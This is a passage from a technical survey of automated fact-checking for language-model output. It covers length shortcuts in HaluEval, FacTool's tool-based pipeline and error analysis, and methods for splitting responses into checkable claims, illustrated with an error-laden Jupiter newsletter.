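A checker can also fail because the text is unlike its training examples, even when it has the right input and applies the right standard. Kryściński and colleagues showed this in 2019 by training the same underlying model on two different sets of data and testing both versions on summaries. Each version was given the source document and had to decide whether the document supported a sentence. The version trained on FEVER's claims had a balanced accuracy of 52.07%, barely better than guessing, while FactCC, trained on edited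 news sentences, reached 74.15%.

It isn't always possible to separate the causes of a checker's poor performance. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a system that looks for factual errors in peer reviews of scientific papers. Replacing its usual verifier with the larger version of MiniCheck lowered its AUROC from 63.0% to 54.0%, not far above guessing, and the smaller version had much the same effect. One likely reason is that MiniCheck can compare a reviewer's statement only with the paper, while some statements depend on outside knowledge. But when the usual verifier handled those statements and the larger MiniCheck handled the rest, the AUROC was still only 56.8%. This suggests MiniCheck also had trouble with the statements it could check, perhaps because reviews are unlike its training text.

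### A detector that lost its reference text

Removing the reference text from a checker's input can show whether the checker uses it. Chundru and Biswas ran this test on DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (September 2026). They first trained the model on HaluEval, a benchmark of 30,000 responses, half of them hallucinated responses that ChatGPT was instructed to write. The resulting detector receives a prompt, a reference text and a response, and outputs the probability that the response is hallucinated. They then removed the reference text from the test examples and scored the same detector again.

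| Task | F1 with the reference | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Answers to questions | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The detector clearly needed the source to check summaries. Half the examples are hallucinated, so flagging every example would give an F1 of 0.67, and the detector's 0.73 without the source is only a little better. It hardly needed the reference on questions, and Chundru and Biswas suggest this is because the wrong answers contain implausible names or numbers, which the detector can recognise from the question and answer alone. They take the fall in overall F1, from 0.91 to 0.82, as confirmation that the detector compares responses with the reference instead of relying on superficial patterns.

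High scores on HaluEval's questions may come from surface features of the answers. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six such features, including length and the number of negations. Without seeing the question or the reference, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 97.3%. The wrong answers averaged 11.2 words and the right ones 2.3, so a detector could do very well by flagging long answers.

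Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) also found in *PARALLAX* that HaluEval's labels can be predicted from wording, with an AUROC of 98%. This is weaker evidence because their measure compares the right and wrong answers with each other, whereas a detector in use is given only one answer.

The same pattern appears outside HaluEval. In a set of questions about financial filings, *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports an average of 76.5 words for hallucinated answers and 35.0 for faithful ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers also tend to be longer when a model produces them naturally. Length is therefore sometimes a real clue, but it can't replace checking because an accurate answer can also be long.

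Cues in the way HaluEval was built could therefore account for nearly all of the detector's success on questions. We don't know whether they do, because Namjoo and colleagues didn't test this detector, and Chundru and Biswas didn't control for length. Removing the reference again, with right and wrong answers matched for length, could settle this. Until then, the 0.97 on questions is poor evidence that the detector checks answers against a source.

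The detector also failed on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims with evidence attached. It labelled nearly all of them as hallucinated, and its F1 of 0.52 is the score it would get by flagging every claim. Chundru and Biswas attribute this to technical vocabulary and hedged language that were absent from its training data. Length may have contributed, since SciFact's claims are full sentences, closer in length to HaluEval's wrong answers than to its right ones. If so, the detector would also tend to flag the sentences in a newsletter.

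### The case for specialised checkers

Specialised checkers are still a reasonable choice for users who need only one task and already have the input it requires. A news site that summarises its own articles always has the article to check against, and many software teams already maintain tests.

Speed is one advantage of these checkers. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with questions, HHEM took 10 minutes to judge the answers, while a method based on a large language model took three hours. Their accuracy was about the same: 76.9% for HHEM, and 75.3% and 76.9% for two versions of the slower method.

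Small models can also be precise when they are confident. Hobbs and Hinson's system accepts a claim without consulting its slower, more expensive model if both of its fast models find strong support in the source. This settled 20% of the claims, and the other 80% still needed the slower model. Of the claims accepted this way, 98.7% were supported, compared with about 78% of all claims in the benchmark, so the fast models' confidence was informative.

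Their verdicts are also easier to audit. A FEVER-style checker returns the sentences behind its label, QAGS shows which answers disagree, and a failed test gives an input anyone can rerun. One version of FactCC marks the relevant words in the source and the summary, and people who used the markings found them helpful. It was slightly less accurate than the version without markings, at 72.88% against 74.15%.

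Even an imperfect detector can reduce the errors readers see. Niu and colleagues had their trained model choose between responses from two weaker chatbots. Responses picked at random contained hallucinations in 52.4% of cases, and picking the response with fewer detected errors cut this to 41.1%. Accepting only responses with no detected errors lowered the rate to 19.3% but left 122 of the 450 requests unanswered.

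## FacTool: one procedure for prose, code, arithmetic and citations

To use specialised checkers on the newsletter, the teacher would have to sort it into parts, choose a checker for each and supply any input it lacks. FacTool, a program Chern and colleagues released in July 2023, was the first full attempt to have a language model do this work. The model finds the claims and works out what to look up or run for each one. FacTool then compares each claim with the result.

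FacTool can apply one procedure to prose, code, arithmetic and citations because Chern and colleagues count a claim as factual if evidence supports it under the rules of its field.

### Five steps, four versions

Every check goes through the same five steps:

1. *Claim extraction.* A language model lists the claims in the response, following a written definition of what counts as a claim.
2. *Query generation.* The model turns each claim into queries, which may be search phrases, test inputs or short programs.
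3. *Tool querying.* FacTool sends the queries to a search engine, Google Scholar or a Python interpreter.
4. *Evidence collection.* It gathers what the tools return.
5. *Verdict.* It compares each claim with its evidence and labels the claim true or false.

A single false claim makes the whole response false. ChatGPT extracts the claims, and either ChatGPT or GPT-4 does the rest of the language work. The four versions of FacTool differ in what they put into these steps:

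| | Claim | Evidence | Condition for "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | One fact in fewer than 15 words | Extracts from Google results | A language model finds the claim factual in light of the extracts |
| Code | A whole block of code | Outputs of three generated programs | The code gives the majority output on every test input |
| Maths | One calculation and its answer | The calculation, run in Python | The answers match |
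| Citations | Title, year and authors | The first Google Scholar result | Title and year match, and the result lists every author named |

The definition of a claim is just an instruction to the model, so a developer can add a new kind of claim without collecting examples and training a new extractor.

### Prose

For prose, FacTool instructs the model to write claims that make sense on their own, so "Galileo saw four of its moons in 1610" should become "Galileo saw four of Jupiter's moons in 1610". The model then writes two search queries for each claim, and FacTool collects the short extracts that Google returns.

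Chern and colleagues ran this version on the newsletter's opening claim, that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn. One of the queries was "Which planet is less dense Jupiter or Saturn?", and the search returned evidence that contradicted the claim. One extract gave densities of 1.33 for Jupiter and 0.687 for Saturn, and another named Saturn as the least dense planet. GPT-4 nevertheless labeled the claim as true, on the grounds that both extracts supported it.

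FacTool has to label a claim true or false even when a search finds nothing useful. Its instructions require the model to give multiple pieces of evidence before calling a claim false, but not before calling one true. If a search for *The Banded Giant* returned only pages about Jupiter, the model would have to guess.

### Code

For code, FacTool has to create the test suite that the teacher lacks. A language model writes three calls to the function, t₁ to t₃, and three solutions of its own to the user's request, s₁ to s₃. FacTool runs every solution on every input and takes the most common output as the correct one. If P is the program in the response, the rule is

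$$\hat{y}_j = \text{majority}\big(s_1(t_j),\, s_2(t_j),\, s_3(t_j)\big), \qquad P \text{ is "true" if } P(t_j) = \hat{y}_j \text{ for every } j$$

Suppose one of the calls is `light_minutes(18_000_000)`. If two of the three solutions convert the result to minutes, the majority output is 1, and FacTool flags the newsletter's function for returning 60. But it would also flag a corrected function if most of the solutions used a slightly different speed of light.

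The solutions also depend on a clear request. Chern and colleagues tested this version on programming exercises that spell out what each function should do. But the teacher asked only for "a little Python", so three solutions written from that request might do unrelated things.

The vote protects against mistakes that the solutions don't share. If each solution were wrong on 20% of inputs, independently of the others, at least two of the three would be wrong on about 10%. If they all failed on the same inputs, the vote would still be wrong on 20%.

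For example, one exercise asks how often the digit 7 appears in the numbers below n that are divisible by 11 or 13. ChatGPT's program counted the numbers that contain a 7, so it counted 77 once instead of twice. For n = 100, the correct result is 3. When ChatGPT also wrote the three solutions, two of them made the same mistake and returned 2, so FacTool accepted the program. When GPT-4 wrote them, all three returned 3, and FacTool caught the error.

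### Arithmetic and citations

The maths version extracts each calculation and its stated answer, and has the model rewrite them in Python. The product in the newsletter would become something like `print(5.2 * 150_000_000 == 870_000_000)`, which prints `False`. This version doesn't check whether the Earth is 150 million km from the Sun. If the newsletter had said that Jupiter is six times as far away and multiplied correctly, the calculation would have passed.

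FacTool checks a citation by searching Google Scholar for the title and comparing the citation with the first result. The title and year must match exactly, ignoring capitalization, and a language model checks that all the authors' last names appear in the result. A citation to *The Banded Giant* should fail because no such book exists.

FacTool can also reject a citation of a real book. In a demonstration that Chern and colleagues published with the software, the response cites the well-known textbook *Data Mining: Concepts and Techniques* by Han, Kamber and Pei. The first search result was a 2013 item with a similar title by another author, so FacTool marked the title, authors and year as wrong. FacTool also doesn't check whether a cited work supports the sentence that cites it.

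### Test sets and reported scores

Chern and colleagues tested FacTool on responses written by ChatGPT:

- **Prose:** 50 answers to questions from sources such as the website Quora, containing 233 claims.
- **Code:** solutions to the 164 exercises in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems with tests.
- **Maths:** solutions to 100 word problems from GSM-Hard, which takes school-level problems and replaces their numbers with larger ones. They contain 284 calculations.
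- **Citations:** 100 short literature reviews in fields such as law and medicine, with 186 citations.

The FacTool paper compares FacTool with *self-checking*, in which the same model judges the text without tools, given either no worked examples (*zero-shot*) or three. The table gives F1 in percent for GPT-4, using whichever form of self-checking scored higher.

| | FacTool, claims | Self-check, claims | FacTool, responses | Self-check, responses |
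|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 89.09 | 86.61 | 71.79 | 65.67 |
| Code | 92.11 | 85.26 | 92.11 | 85.26 |
| Maths | 98.97 | 95.77 | 80.36 | 70.59 |
| Citations | 95.24 | 36.71 | 94.74 | 21.54 |

The two code scores are the same because the whole program is the claim. The largest gap is for citations, where GPT-4, given three examples to follow, passed 48 of the 90 reviews that contained a false citation and FacTool passed none.

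### Counting the errors it caught

These scores count true claims as positives. On the prose claims, zero-shot self-checking with GPT-4 scored 84.99%, slightly below the 86% that approving every claim would score. A teacher who wants to find errors needs scores that count false claims as positives, and the published rates are precise enough to calculate them.

FacTool with GPT-4 caught 45 of the 56 false prose claims and wrongly flagged 26 true ones. With errors as positives, its precision is 63%, its recall 80% and its F1 71%. Zero-shot self-checking caught 30 errors and wrongly flagged 27 true claims, for an F1 of 53%. Searching the web therefore caught 50% more errors with about the same number of false alarms. This raised F1 by 18 points, compared with about 4 points (84.99 to 89.09) when true claims are the positives.

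The same calculation for the other tests gives these results for FacTool with GPT-4:

| | Errors caught | Correct items wrongly flagged | F1 for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose claims | 45 of 56 | 26 of 177 | 71% |
| Prose responses | 25 of 27 | 9 of 23 | 82% |
| Programs | 41 of 53 | 6 of 111 | 82% |
| Calculations | 38 of 38 | 5 of 246 | 94% |
| Maths solutions | 33 of 53 | 2 of 47 | 75% |
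| Citations | 153 of 153 | 3 of 33 | 99% |
| Literature reviews | 90 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 99% |

(Chern and colleagues list 109 correct and 55 wrong programs in their description of the data, but their scores fit 111 and 53.)

The FacTool paper reports that on prose claims, ChatGPT did better by checking itself zero-shot than by running FacTool, with an F1 of 84.88% against 81.25%. Those scores treat true claims as positives. With errors as positives, the ranking reverses, and FacTool's F1 is 59% against 36% for self-checking. FacTool caught 43 of the 56 errors, while self-checking caught only 16. But FacTool also wrongly flagged 47 true claims, compared with 17 for self-checking, so a user who is more concerned about false alarms might still prefer self-checking.

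In *OpenFactCheck*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the prose test with a version of GPT-3.5 and scored true and false claims separately. FacTool's F1 on the false claims was 53%, compared with 39% for flagging every claim. On a second set of 532 claims, it scored 43%, the same as flagging every claim. Checking both sets cost about $15 in total and took half an hour. A system built on GPT-4 did better on both sets, but cost about $40 and took nearly eight hours.

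### What the tests leave out

The prose test can't show whether FacTool overlooks claims. Chern and colleagues used FacTool's own method to extract the 233 claims and then labelled them, so any error the extractor missed isn't among the 56. They also marked a response as wrong only if one of its extracted claims was false, so the response-level scores don't account for missed errors either.

FacTool tests the extractor separately, on 100 news summaries that people had split into facts. For each extracted claim, it finds the most similar human-written one, then averages the similarities. The claims matched well, but this measure doesn't penalise omissions, so an extractor that returned one claim exactly matching a human-written one and ignored the rest of the summary would get a perfect score.

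The prose answers were also short, averaging fewer than five claims each. Joko and colleagues' WildChat replies averaged 12 claims, though with a different extraction method.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One claim says that the digital artwork *Everydays: The First 5000 Days* sold for $69 million. The price was $69.3 million, and Chern and colleagues count the claim as false and list it among FacTool's successes. Many readers would accept the rounded figure. A checker this strict might also flag the newsletter's rounded figure of 150 million km.

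### Where FacTool goes wrong

Many of ChatGPT's mistakes on prose came from failing to use evidence it already had. It rejected the claim that modern fortune cookies were invented in the United States, even though it explained that a man in San Francisco had created them. It also rejected the claim that Sonia Sotomayor is a female Supreme Court justice because the claim didn't mention that she was the first Latina on the court. GPT-4 made fewer errors of this kind, but its mistake about Jupiter's density was one.

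FacTool also made mistakes when sources conflicted, even trivially. It misjudged the claim that Jupiter has a density of 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre after one extract gave 1.33 and another 1.326. Vague claims, such as "Fortune cookies are enjoyed by people all over the world", led to errors too, because the verdict depends on how one reads them.

The code version missed errors when its test inputs were too similar or when its generated solutions shared the error. One exercise asked for the number of vowels in a word, and ChatGPT's program did not count capital vowels. All three generated inputs were in lower case, so the program passed. In another exercise, a function had to write numbers in binary between two markers. The inputs included zero, which ChatGPT's program got wrong, but every generated solution made the same mistake.

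FacTool can flag a correct arithmetic answer as wrong because it has been rounded. One solution gave 60,444,034 ÷ 12 as 5,037,002.83, which is correct to two decimal places. The Python check that GPT-4 wrote allowed a difference of only a billionth, so FacTool flagged the answer. For another calculation, GPT-4 had allowed a difference of 0.01. GPT-4 sets the tolerance each time, and the procedure has no rule to keep it consistent.

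FacTool's more serious weakness in maths is that it can pass a wrong solution if the calculations are correct. In one problem, Kylar buys 5,364,765 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. ChatGPT set up an equation and then replaced the unknown total with the full price of every glass. It answered $26,823,825, but the correct total is $21,459,061. FacTool found no errors in the arithmetic and passed the solution.

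This explains why FacTool caught all 38 false calculations but passed 20 of the 53 wrong solutions. The gap is visible because GSM-Hard supplies the correct final answers, which let Chern and colleagues label each solution without relying on the extracted claims. The prose test has no such answers, so errors outside the extracted claims could go unnoticed.

These errors also affect comparisons between chatbots. Chern and colleagues used FacTool with GPT-4 to rank five chatbots on 60 requests, and GPT-4 came first, with 43.3% of its responses judged correct. But FacTool passed only 32% of responses on the prose test, where 46% were correct, and 65% on the maths test, where 47% were correct. The order of the chatbots may still be right, but their scores are probably too low for prose and too high for maths.

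### How task-agnostic it is

Chern and colleagues call FacTool task-agnostic, but Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small Agent Can Also Rock! Empowering Small Language Models as Hallucination Detector*, mark it as not task-agnostic in a comparison of methods. Both descriptions are defensible because the five steps are the same for every kind of text, but a person has to define what counts as a claim, choose the tool and set the verdict rule for each kind.

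In the software that Chern and colleagues released, the user also has to label each response as `kbqa` (for prose), `code`, `math` or `scientific`. This works for a test set in which each response contains only one kind of text. In the demonstration with the data-mining textbook, most of the response explains how people train machine learning systems, but FacTool, set to `scientific`, checked only the four citations.

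The newsletter contains all four kinds of content. With the label `kbqa`, FacTool would search the web for the densities and Galileo's moons but would not run the function. With `math`, it would check little besides the product. The teacher could run FacTool once with each label, but the `kbqa` run might also extract the product and the book as ordinary facts and reach different verdicts from the math and citation runs. FacTool has no rule for choosing between conflicting verdicts.

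A mixed response needs a separate choice of tool for each claim, because even a single sentence can require more than one. The newsletter's second sentence, for example, contains two distances to check with a search and a multiplication to check with a calculator.

### What later systems changed

Cheng and colleagues built HaluAgent, a checker in which the model chooses the tools. It splits a response into sentences, replaces unclear pronouns with what they refer to, and then picks a search engine, calculator, code interpreter, word counter or contradiction check for each sentence. They trained two small open models to do this on about 2,000 worked examples from GPT-4. The trained models could also use two new tools, a translator and a calendar, after reading instructions and two examples.

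On FacTool's data, HaluAgent's larger model, which has 13 billion parameters, correctly labelled 82.0% of prose claims, 87.5% of calculations and 92.4% of citations. FacTool with GPT-4 correctly labelled 84.1%, 98.2% and 98.4%. HaluAgent's results are respectable for a model of that size, but each input contained only one kind of claim, so the scores don't measure how well it chooses tools in a mixed text.

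HaluAgent also reviews its verdicts at the end, partly to catch errors that carry over from one step to the next. Suppose the newsletter then divided its wrong distance of 870 million km by 18 million km a minute and got 48.3 minutes. FacTool's maths version would pass that step because the division is correct, but HaluAgent's review should flag the travel time as wrong.

The review doesn't always work, even in Cheng and colleagues' own example. HaluAgent correctly flags a line that adds 3, 0.5 and 1.5 hours and gets 4. But it doesn't flag the next line, which divides 350 miles by those 4 hours and gets 70 miles an hour instead of 87.5.

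Other papers changed the form of the verdict. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) added the label "not enough evidence", which its annotators needed for 30 of 661 claims even after searching by hand. *FACTS & EVIDENCE* (Boonsanong, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) checks a claim against several web pages separately and shows the user each result. The user can then exclude a type of source, such as blogs, and see how the score changes. Showing the results separately would have revealed the conflict over Jupiter's density, though a person would still have to recognise it as rounding.

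Later agents can also adjust their approach as they work. *Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection* (2025) describes an agent that plans which tools to use for each claim and revises the plan as results come in. The agent in *MERMAID* (2026) alternates between reasoning and searching.

It is not yet clear how much a choice of tools helps a strong model. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, gave GPT-5.4 a web search, two scholarly search tools and a code interpreter, and let it answer "uncertain". It gave a verdict on 89 of 95 claims and got 87 right. With web search alone and no option to abstain, the same model got 93 of the 95 right, and with no tools it got 92. The claims were too few, and too easy for GPT-5.4, to show whether choosing among tools helps.

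## Splitting a long response into checkable claims

A checker can't flag a false statement it didn't extract, and FacTool's test on prose could not count such misses. Later researchers have studied claim extraction, also called *decomposition*, as a separate problem. They disagree about how finely to split a text, and some would often not split it at all.

### Four steps on the Jupiter piece

To extract claims, a checker must first choose a unit, such as a sentence or a single fact. The newsletter's second sentence gives the Earth's distance from the Sun, the ratio 5.2 and a product. A checker that works by sentence keeps these together, while one that works by fact lists three claims. The second checker could also split "Galileo saw four of its moons in 1610" into an observation, a number and a date.

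Next, the extractor drops anything that evidence couldn't confirm or refute, such as the opinion that no planet is lovelier or the instruction to run the code. But a rule that drops all advice would miss the error in "To read more, try *The Banded Giant*", which recommends an invented book. The extractor has to rewrite that advice as the claim it implies, that P. Quillmere published a book with that title in 2018.

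The third step restores missing context, which researchers call *decontextualisation*. "Its moons" becomes "Jupiter's moons", and "Jupiter is 5.2 times as far away" becomes "Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is". Rewriting can also introduce errors. If the splitter added a date and wrote that Galileo saw four moons on 7 January 1610, the claim would be false, because he saw only three that night. The checker would then count the splitter's mistake as an error in the newsletter.

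Finally, the extractor removes duplicate claims. Otherwise, if the newsletter repeated the figure of 870 million km in a closing line, the same error would count twice. A single sentence can also produce duplicates, such as "Galileo saw moons of Jupiter" and "Galileo saw four moons of Jupiter in 1610".

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known early splitter in *FActScore*. They defined an *atomic fact* as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. They tested the splitter on biographies of 183 people, because statements in biographies are mostly specific and beyond debate, and Wikipedia covers the subjects reasonably well. A language model made the first split and human annotators corrected it. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it didn't. These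 mixed sentences are the main argument for splitting, since one verdict can't describe a sentence that is partly right.

The method works less well on other kinds of text. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) point out that it leaves pronouns in the claims it extracts, as in "His notable film credits include The Game", and that it extracts everything, including opinions and hypothetical examples.

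SAFE, a checker that Wei and colleagues released in 2024, splits the text with nearly the same prompt, then adds two steps. It replaces vague references in each claim with names, then checks whether the claim is relevant to the question. Song and colleagues, who built a rival method, say the relevance check sometimes removes claims worth verifying. They estimate that the instructions alone for the two extra steps cost about $1.70 per 100 claims at 2024 prices.

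VeriScore extracts only *verifiable claims* and ignores advice, fiction and opinion. Each claim describes one event or state, with identifying details such as time and place. The model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, and writes claims that make sense alone, so no separate rewriting step is needed.

The table shows how each method should treat two sentences from the newsletter, judging by its design.

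| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One piece of information | One piece of information | One event or state with its details |
| Missing context | Stays missing | A second step restores it | The extractor restores it from nearby sentences |
| Filter | None | Relevance to the question | Verifiability |
| Galileo's moons | "Galileo saw four of its moons" and "Galileo saw its moons in 1610" | The same two claims, with "Jupiter's" for "its" | "Galileo saw four of Jupiter's moons in 1610" |
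| No planet is lovelier | Keeps it | May keep it, as it is about Jupiter | Drops it |

Song and colleagues had three people compare SAFE's claims with VeriScore's for 120 texts. They preferred VeriScore's list in 93% of the 360 judgements, even for biographies. However, the test favoured VeriScore because the judges had to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which VeriScore is designed to produce. Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance check to save money.

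The number of claims VeriScore finds also varies sensibly with the kind of text, with 2.08 per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in creative stories. The stories averaged 34 sentences, so even that low rate yields about one claim per story. This may help explain why more than half of the creative-writing replies in WildChat appeared to contain something worth checking.

### How the extractor changes the result

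In the WildChat sample that Joko and colleagues studied, GPT-4.1 extracted 10.4 claims per conversation with a simple prompt and 30.3 with VeriScore, even though VeriScore's filter is meant to be stricter. People judged 40% of the simple prompt's claims and 64% of VeriScore's to be worth checking. Applying those shares to the full lists gives roughly 12,400 check-worthy claims for the simple prompt and 58,100 for VeriScore, a wider gap than in the total counts.

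Biographies are a poor test of whether two claim extractors agree, because the difference in how many claims they find depends on the text. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compared its own extractor with VeriScore and the older RefChecker, using the same underlying model for all three. On 157 biographies, each extractor found between 21 and 23 claims per response. On the longer and more abstract answers in LongFact, RefChecker found 26 claims per response, TriQua 50 and VeriScore 53.

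The choice of unit also changes accuracy figures. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues graded the same biographies by claim and by sentence in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims but only 46% of the sentences were correct.

### Claims that are too small or too large

Very small claims are often trivial. Song and colleagues' annotators complained that SAFE had produced "3.2 is a number" and had split one statement about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". Such claims are nearly always true, so they raise a response's score though they add no information. If a splitter took the false sentence "Jupiter is less dense than Saturn" and added the claims "Jupiter has a density" and "Saturn has a density", two of the three claims would be true and the false sentence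 would score 67%.

Small claims can also omit a condition that made the original statement true. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer that said the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the claim about the drop but left out the condition, which turned a hypothetical into something close to a forecast.

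Some statements have no smaller parts worth checking. Song and colleagues give the example of the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Evidence that Johnson was impeached would not show whether his impeachment set that precedent.

If claims are too large, a verifier may accept a mostly true passage and miss the error inside it. DyDecomp, a 2025 splitter that decides only whether to break a text up, averaged fewer than two pieces per response on long answers from Microsoft Copilot. A verifier working from those pieces accepted 94% of the supported responses but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. A newer splitter produced about 31 claims per response, and the same kind of check then caught 50% of the unsupported responses but accepted only 61% of the supported ones. Neither method did much better than guessing overall,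 with balanced accuracies of 51% and 56%. Both results come from *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026).

Scoring large claims can also be unfairly harsh. If a splitter keeps "Galileo saw four of Jupiter's moons in 1610" as one claim, an error in the year would make the whole claim fail, even if the rest were right.

### TriQua: separating a claim from its details

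TriQua, from August 2026, tries to keep the context without merging everything into one verdict. It writes a simple fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object. For a more complex fact it adds *qualifiers*, which are labelled details such as a time or a place. The Galileo sentence would become

$$(\text{Galileo},\ \text{saw},\ \text{four of Jupiter's moons}),\quad \{\text{time}: 1610\}$$

The search query uses the whole fact, so the search for evidence includes the context. The verifier then marks which part is wrong. The triple counts as one unit and each qualifier as another, so a wrong year would halve this sentence's score. If a qualifier appears in several facts, TriQua counts it only once.

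Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared the three splitters using Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, for both splitting and verifying. The first row below shows the average gap between each method's score for a biography and the score based on human labels. The next two rows show Qwen's ratings of claim quality, and a second model ranked the methods in the same order. The last row covers short claims that came with their evidence.

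| | RefChecker | VeriScore | TriQua | No splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap from human score, in points | 8.5 | 9.0 | 8.2 | – |
| LongFact claims faithful to the response | 92.9% | 97.0% | 98.5% | – |
| LongFact claims that make sense alone | 91.3% | 98.0% | 95.4% | – |
| F1 on short claims | 81.1% | 83.6% | 85.9% | 86.2% |

The differences on biographies are small, and they probably come more from how each method counts facts than from how it splits the text. The human scores count atomic facts, so a method that also counts small units has an advantage. When Liu, Thoma and Rettinger kept TriQua's facts but scored each as a whole, its gap from the human scores grew to 9.2 points, slightly worse than VeriScore's.

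On LongFact, RefChecker, which uses only triples, distorted 7% of the claims. VeriScore's claims were the easiest to understand alone, but it sometimes added information that the response didn't contain. TriQua added less information than VeriScore but left slightly more claims incomplete.

### Training the splitter to suit the verifier

Splitters and verifiers usually come from separate projects, so a splitter may produce claims of a size the verifier handles badly. In February 2026, Magomere and colleagues trained a splitter to suit one verifier, which they left unchanged. The splitter is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, and the verifier is a version of MiniCheck.

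For each sentence, the splitter works through four stages in one pass:

1. It decides whether the sentence contains anything verifiable.
2. It rewrites that part to make sense alone, or reports that it can't.
3. It notes relations that must survive the split, such as cause, time, comparison or negation.
4. It writes the claims.

The splitter first learned from 13,700 examples by a much larger model. It then practised on 2,300 passages whose truth was known, and received a reward for each attempt. One part of the reward depends on the verifier. If the verifier gives the m claims from a passage probabilities p₁ to p_m of being supported, and ℓ is 1 for a supported passage and 0 otherwise, then

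$$r_{\text{ver}} = 1 - (\bar{p} - \ell)^2, \qquad \bar{p} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m)^{1/m}$$

Suppose the passage is the newsletter's sentence about distances, which is false, so ℓ = 0. If the splitter leaves the sentence whole and the verifier gives it a probability of 0.6, the reward is 0.64. If the splitter separates the two correct distances from the incorrect product, and the verifier gives the three claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, their geometric mean is 0.43. The reward rises to 0.81 because the split exposes the error.

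The reward also depends on the output's format and the quality of each claim, as judged by a larger model. The quality check was important. When trained with only the format and verifier rewards, and without first learning from examples, the splitter produced fewer claims per sentence (1.49, down from 2.00 before training). Its F1 rose from 67.5% to 72.7% on biographies like those in its training data, but fell from 68.6% to 64.9% on FELM, a set of questions about world knowledge.

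Averaged over six test settings, the full method gave the best results:

| Splitter | Claims per input | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| Same instructions, untrained | 7.8 | 69.2% |
| Trained splitter | 8.1 | 71.8% |

The gain over VeriScore is 2 points, but on FELM the untrained version did slightly better, at 68.6% against 67.2%. Magomere and colleagues also tested the splitter with a verifier it had not trained with. The trained splitter beat the untrained one in five of six settings, so most of what it learned is useful with a different verifier. On the long Copilot responses, however, its F1 was only 19%, compared with 25% for the untrained version, because this verifier rejected too many claims when a response contained 30 or more.

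### How often splitters make mistakes

Estimates of how many claims are split incorrectly range from almost none to most. The lowest comes from Bouchard and colleagues' study of uncertainty, in which two of the researchers read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 responses. They found that 409 claims matched the response, 397 made sense on their own, and the model had missed three.

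Liu, Zhang and colleagues had four annotators examine 451 claims that SAFE's extractor had taken from answers to real users' prompts. About 13% were incomplete. Half of these lacked a condition, like the claim about gold, and 38% had an unclear reference. The extractor also missed an average of 1.24 claims per response that linked statements by cause or time.

In *FASTFACT*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) report the highest figure, finding faults in 39 of the 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one 19-sentence response.

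Much of this range comes from different definitions of a mistake. Wan and colleagues counted repeated and self-evident claims as faults, but the audit of 410 claims did not check for either. The claim "3.2 is a number" could pass all of the audit's tests because it is faithful to the response and clear without context. The texts also differed. The audited responses covered encyclopaedia topics with few opinions or conditions, such as people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The audit is therefore good evidence that a 2025 model can list the facts in such text, but weaker evidence about cover letters, advice or the newsletter.

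Wan and colleagues' system extracts claims from several sentences at a time, which reduces repetition and calls to the model. When people corrected its output for a set of long answers, they removed or rewrote about 2.2 of the 17 claims per response and added another 2.2 that the system had missed.

Some splitting errors can be repaired. Liu, Zhang and colleagues use three language models to look for incomplete and missing claims, and treat a claim as suspect if any of the three flags it. Together, they found 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing ones that people had identified. Another step rewrites the incomplete claims and adds the missing ones. This cut missing claims by 37% but required several more model calls.

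### Checking without splitting

For short claims, splitting can do more harm than good. In the TriQua tests, the verifier did best when it read the original claim whole. This beat TriQua by 0.3 points, and by 4.1 points with a smaller version of Qwen. One reason is that a split claim is rejected if any of its parts is rejected. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true statements, and these errors are independent, it will reject about 19% of true claims split into four. Consistent with this, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger found that most of the gap came from rejecting supported claims. But their test supplied the evidence, so it could not show whether smaller claims make better search queries.

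Splitting a response into claims helps more when the text is long. Bouchard and colleagues had two models grade the same items as correct or incorrect, and the models agreed on 89–92% of claims but only 82–85% of sentences. When the researchers used a model's uncertainty to find errors, the best claim-level detector had an AUROC 5 to 12 points higher than the best sentence-level one in all ten combinations of model and data set.

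*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits only the sentences that seem to need it. It first removes sentences with nothing to check, then lists the pairs of things that each remaining sentence connects. These pairs form a graph. If the graph is connected and no two things in it are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, it judges each pair separately, with the full sentence as context. If the evidence doesn't settle some pairs, a model rewrites those parts as claims and searches again.

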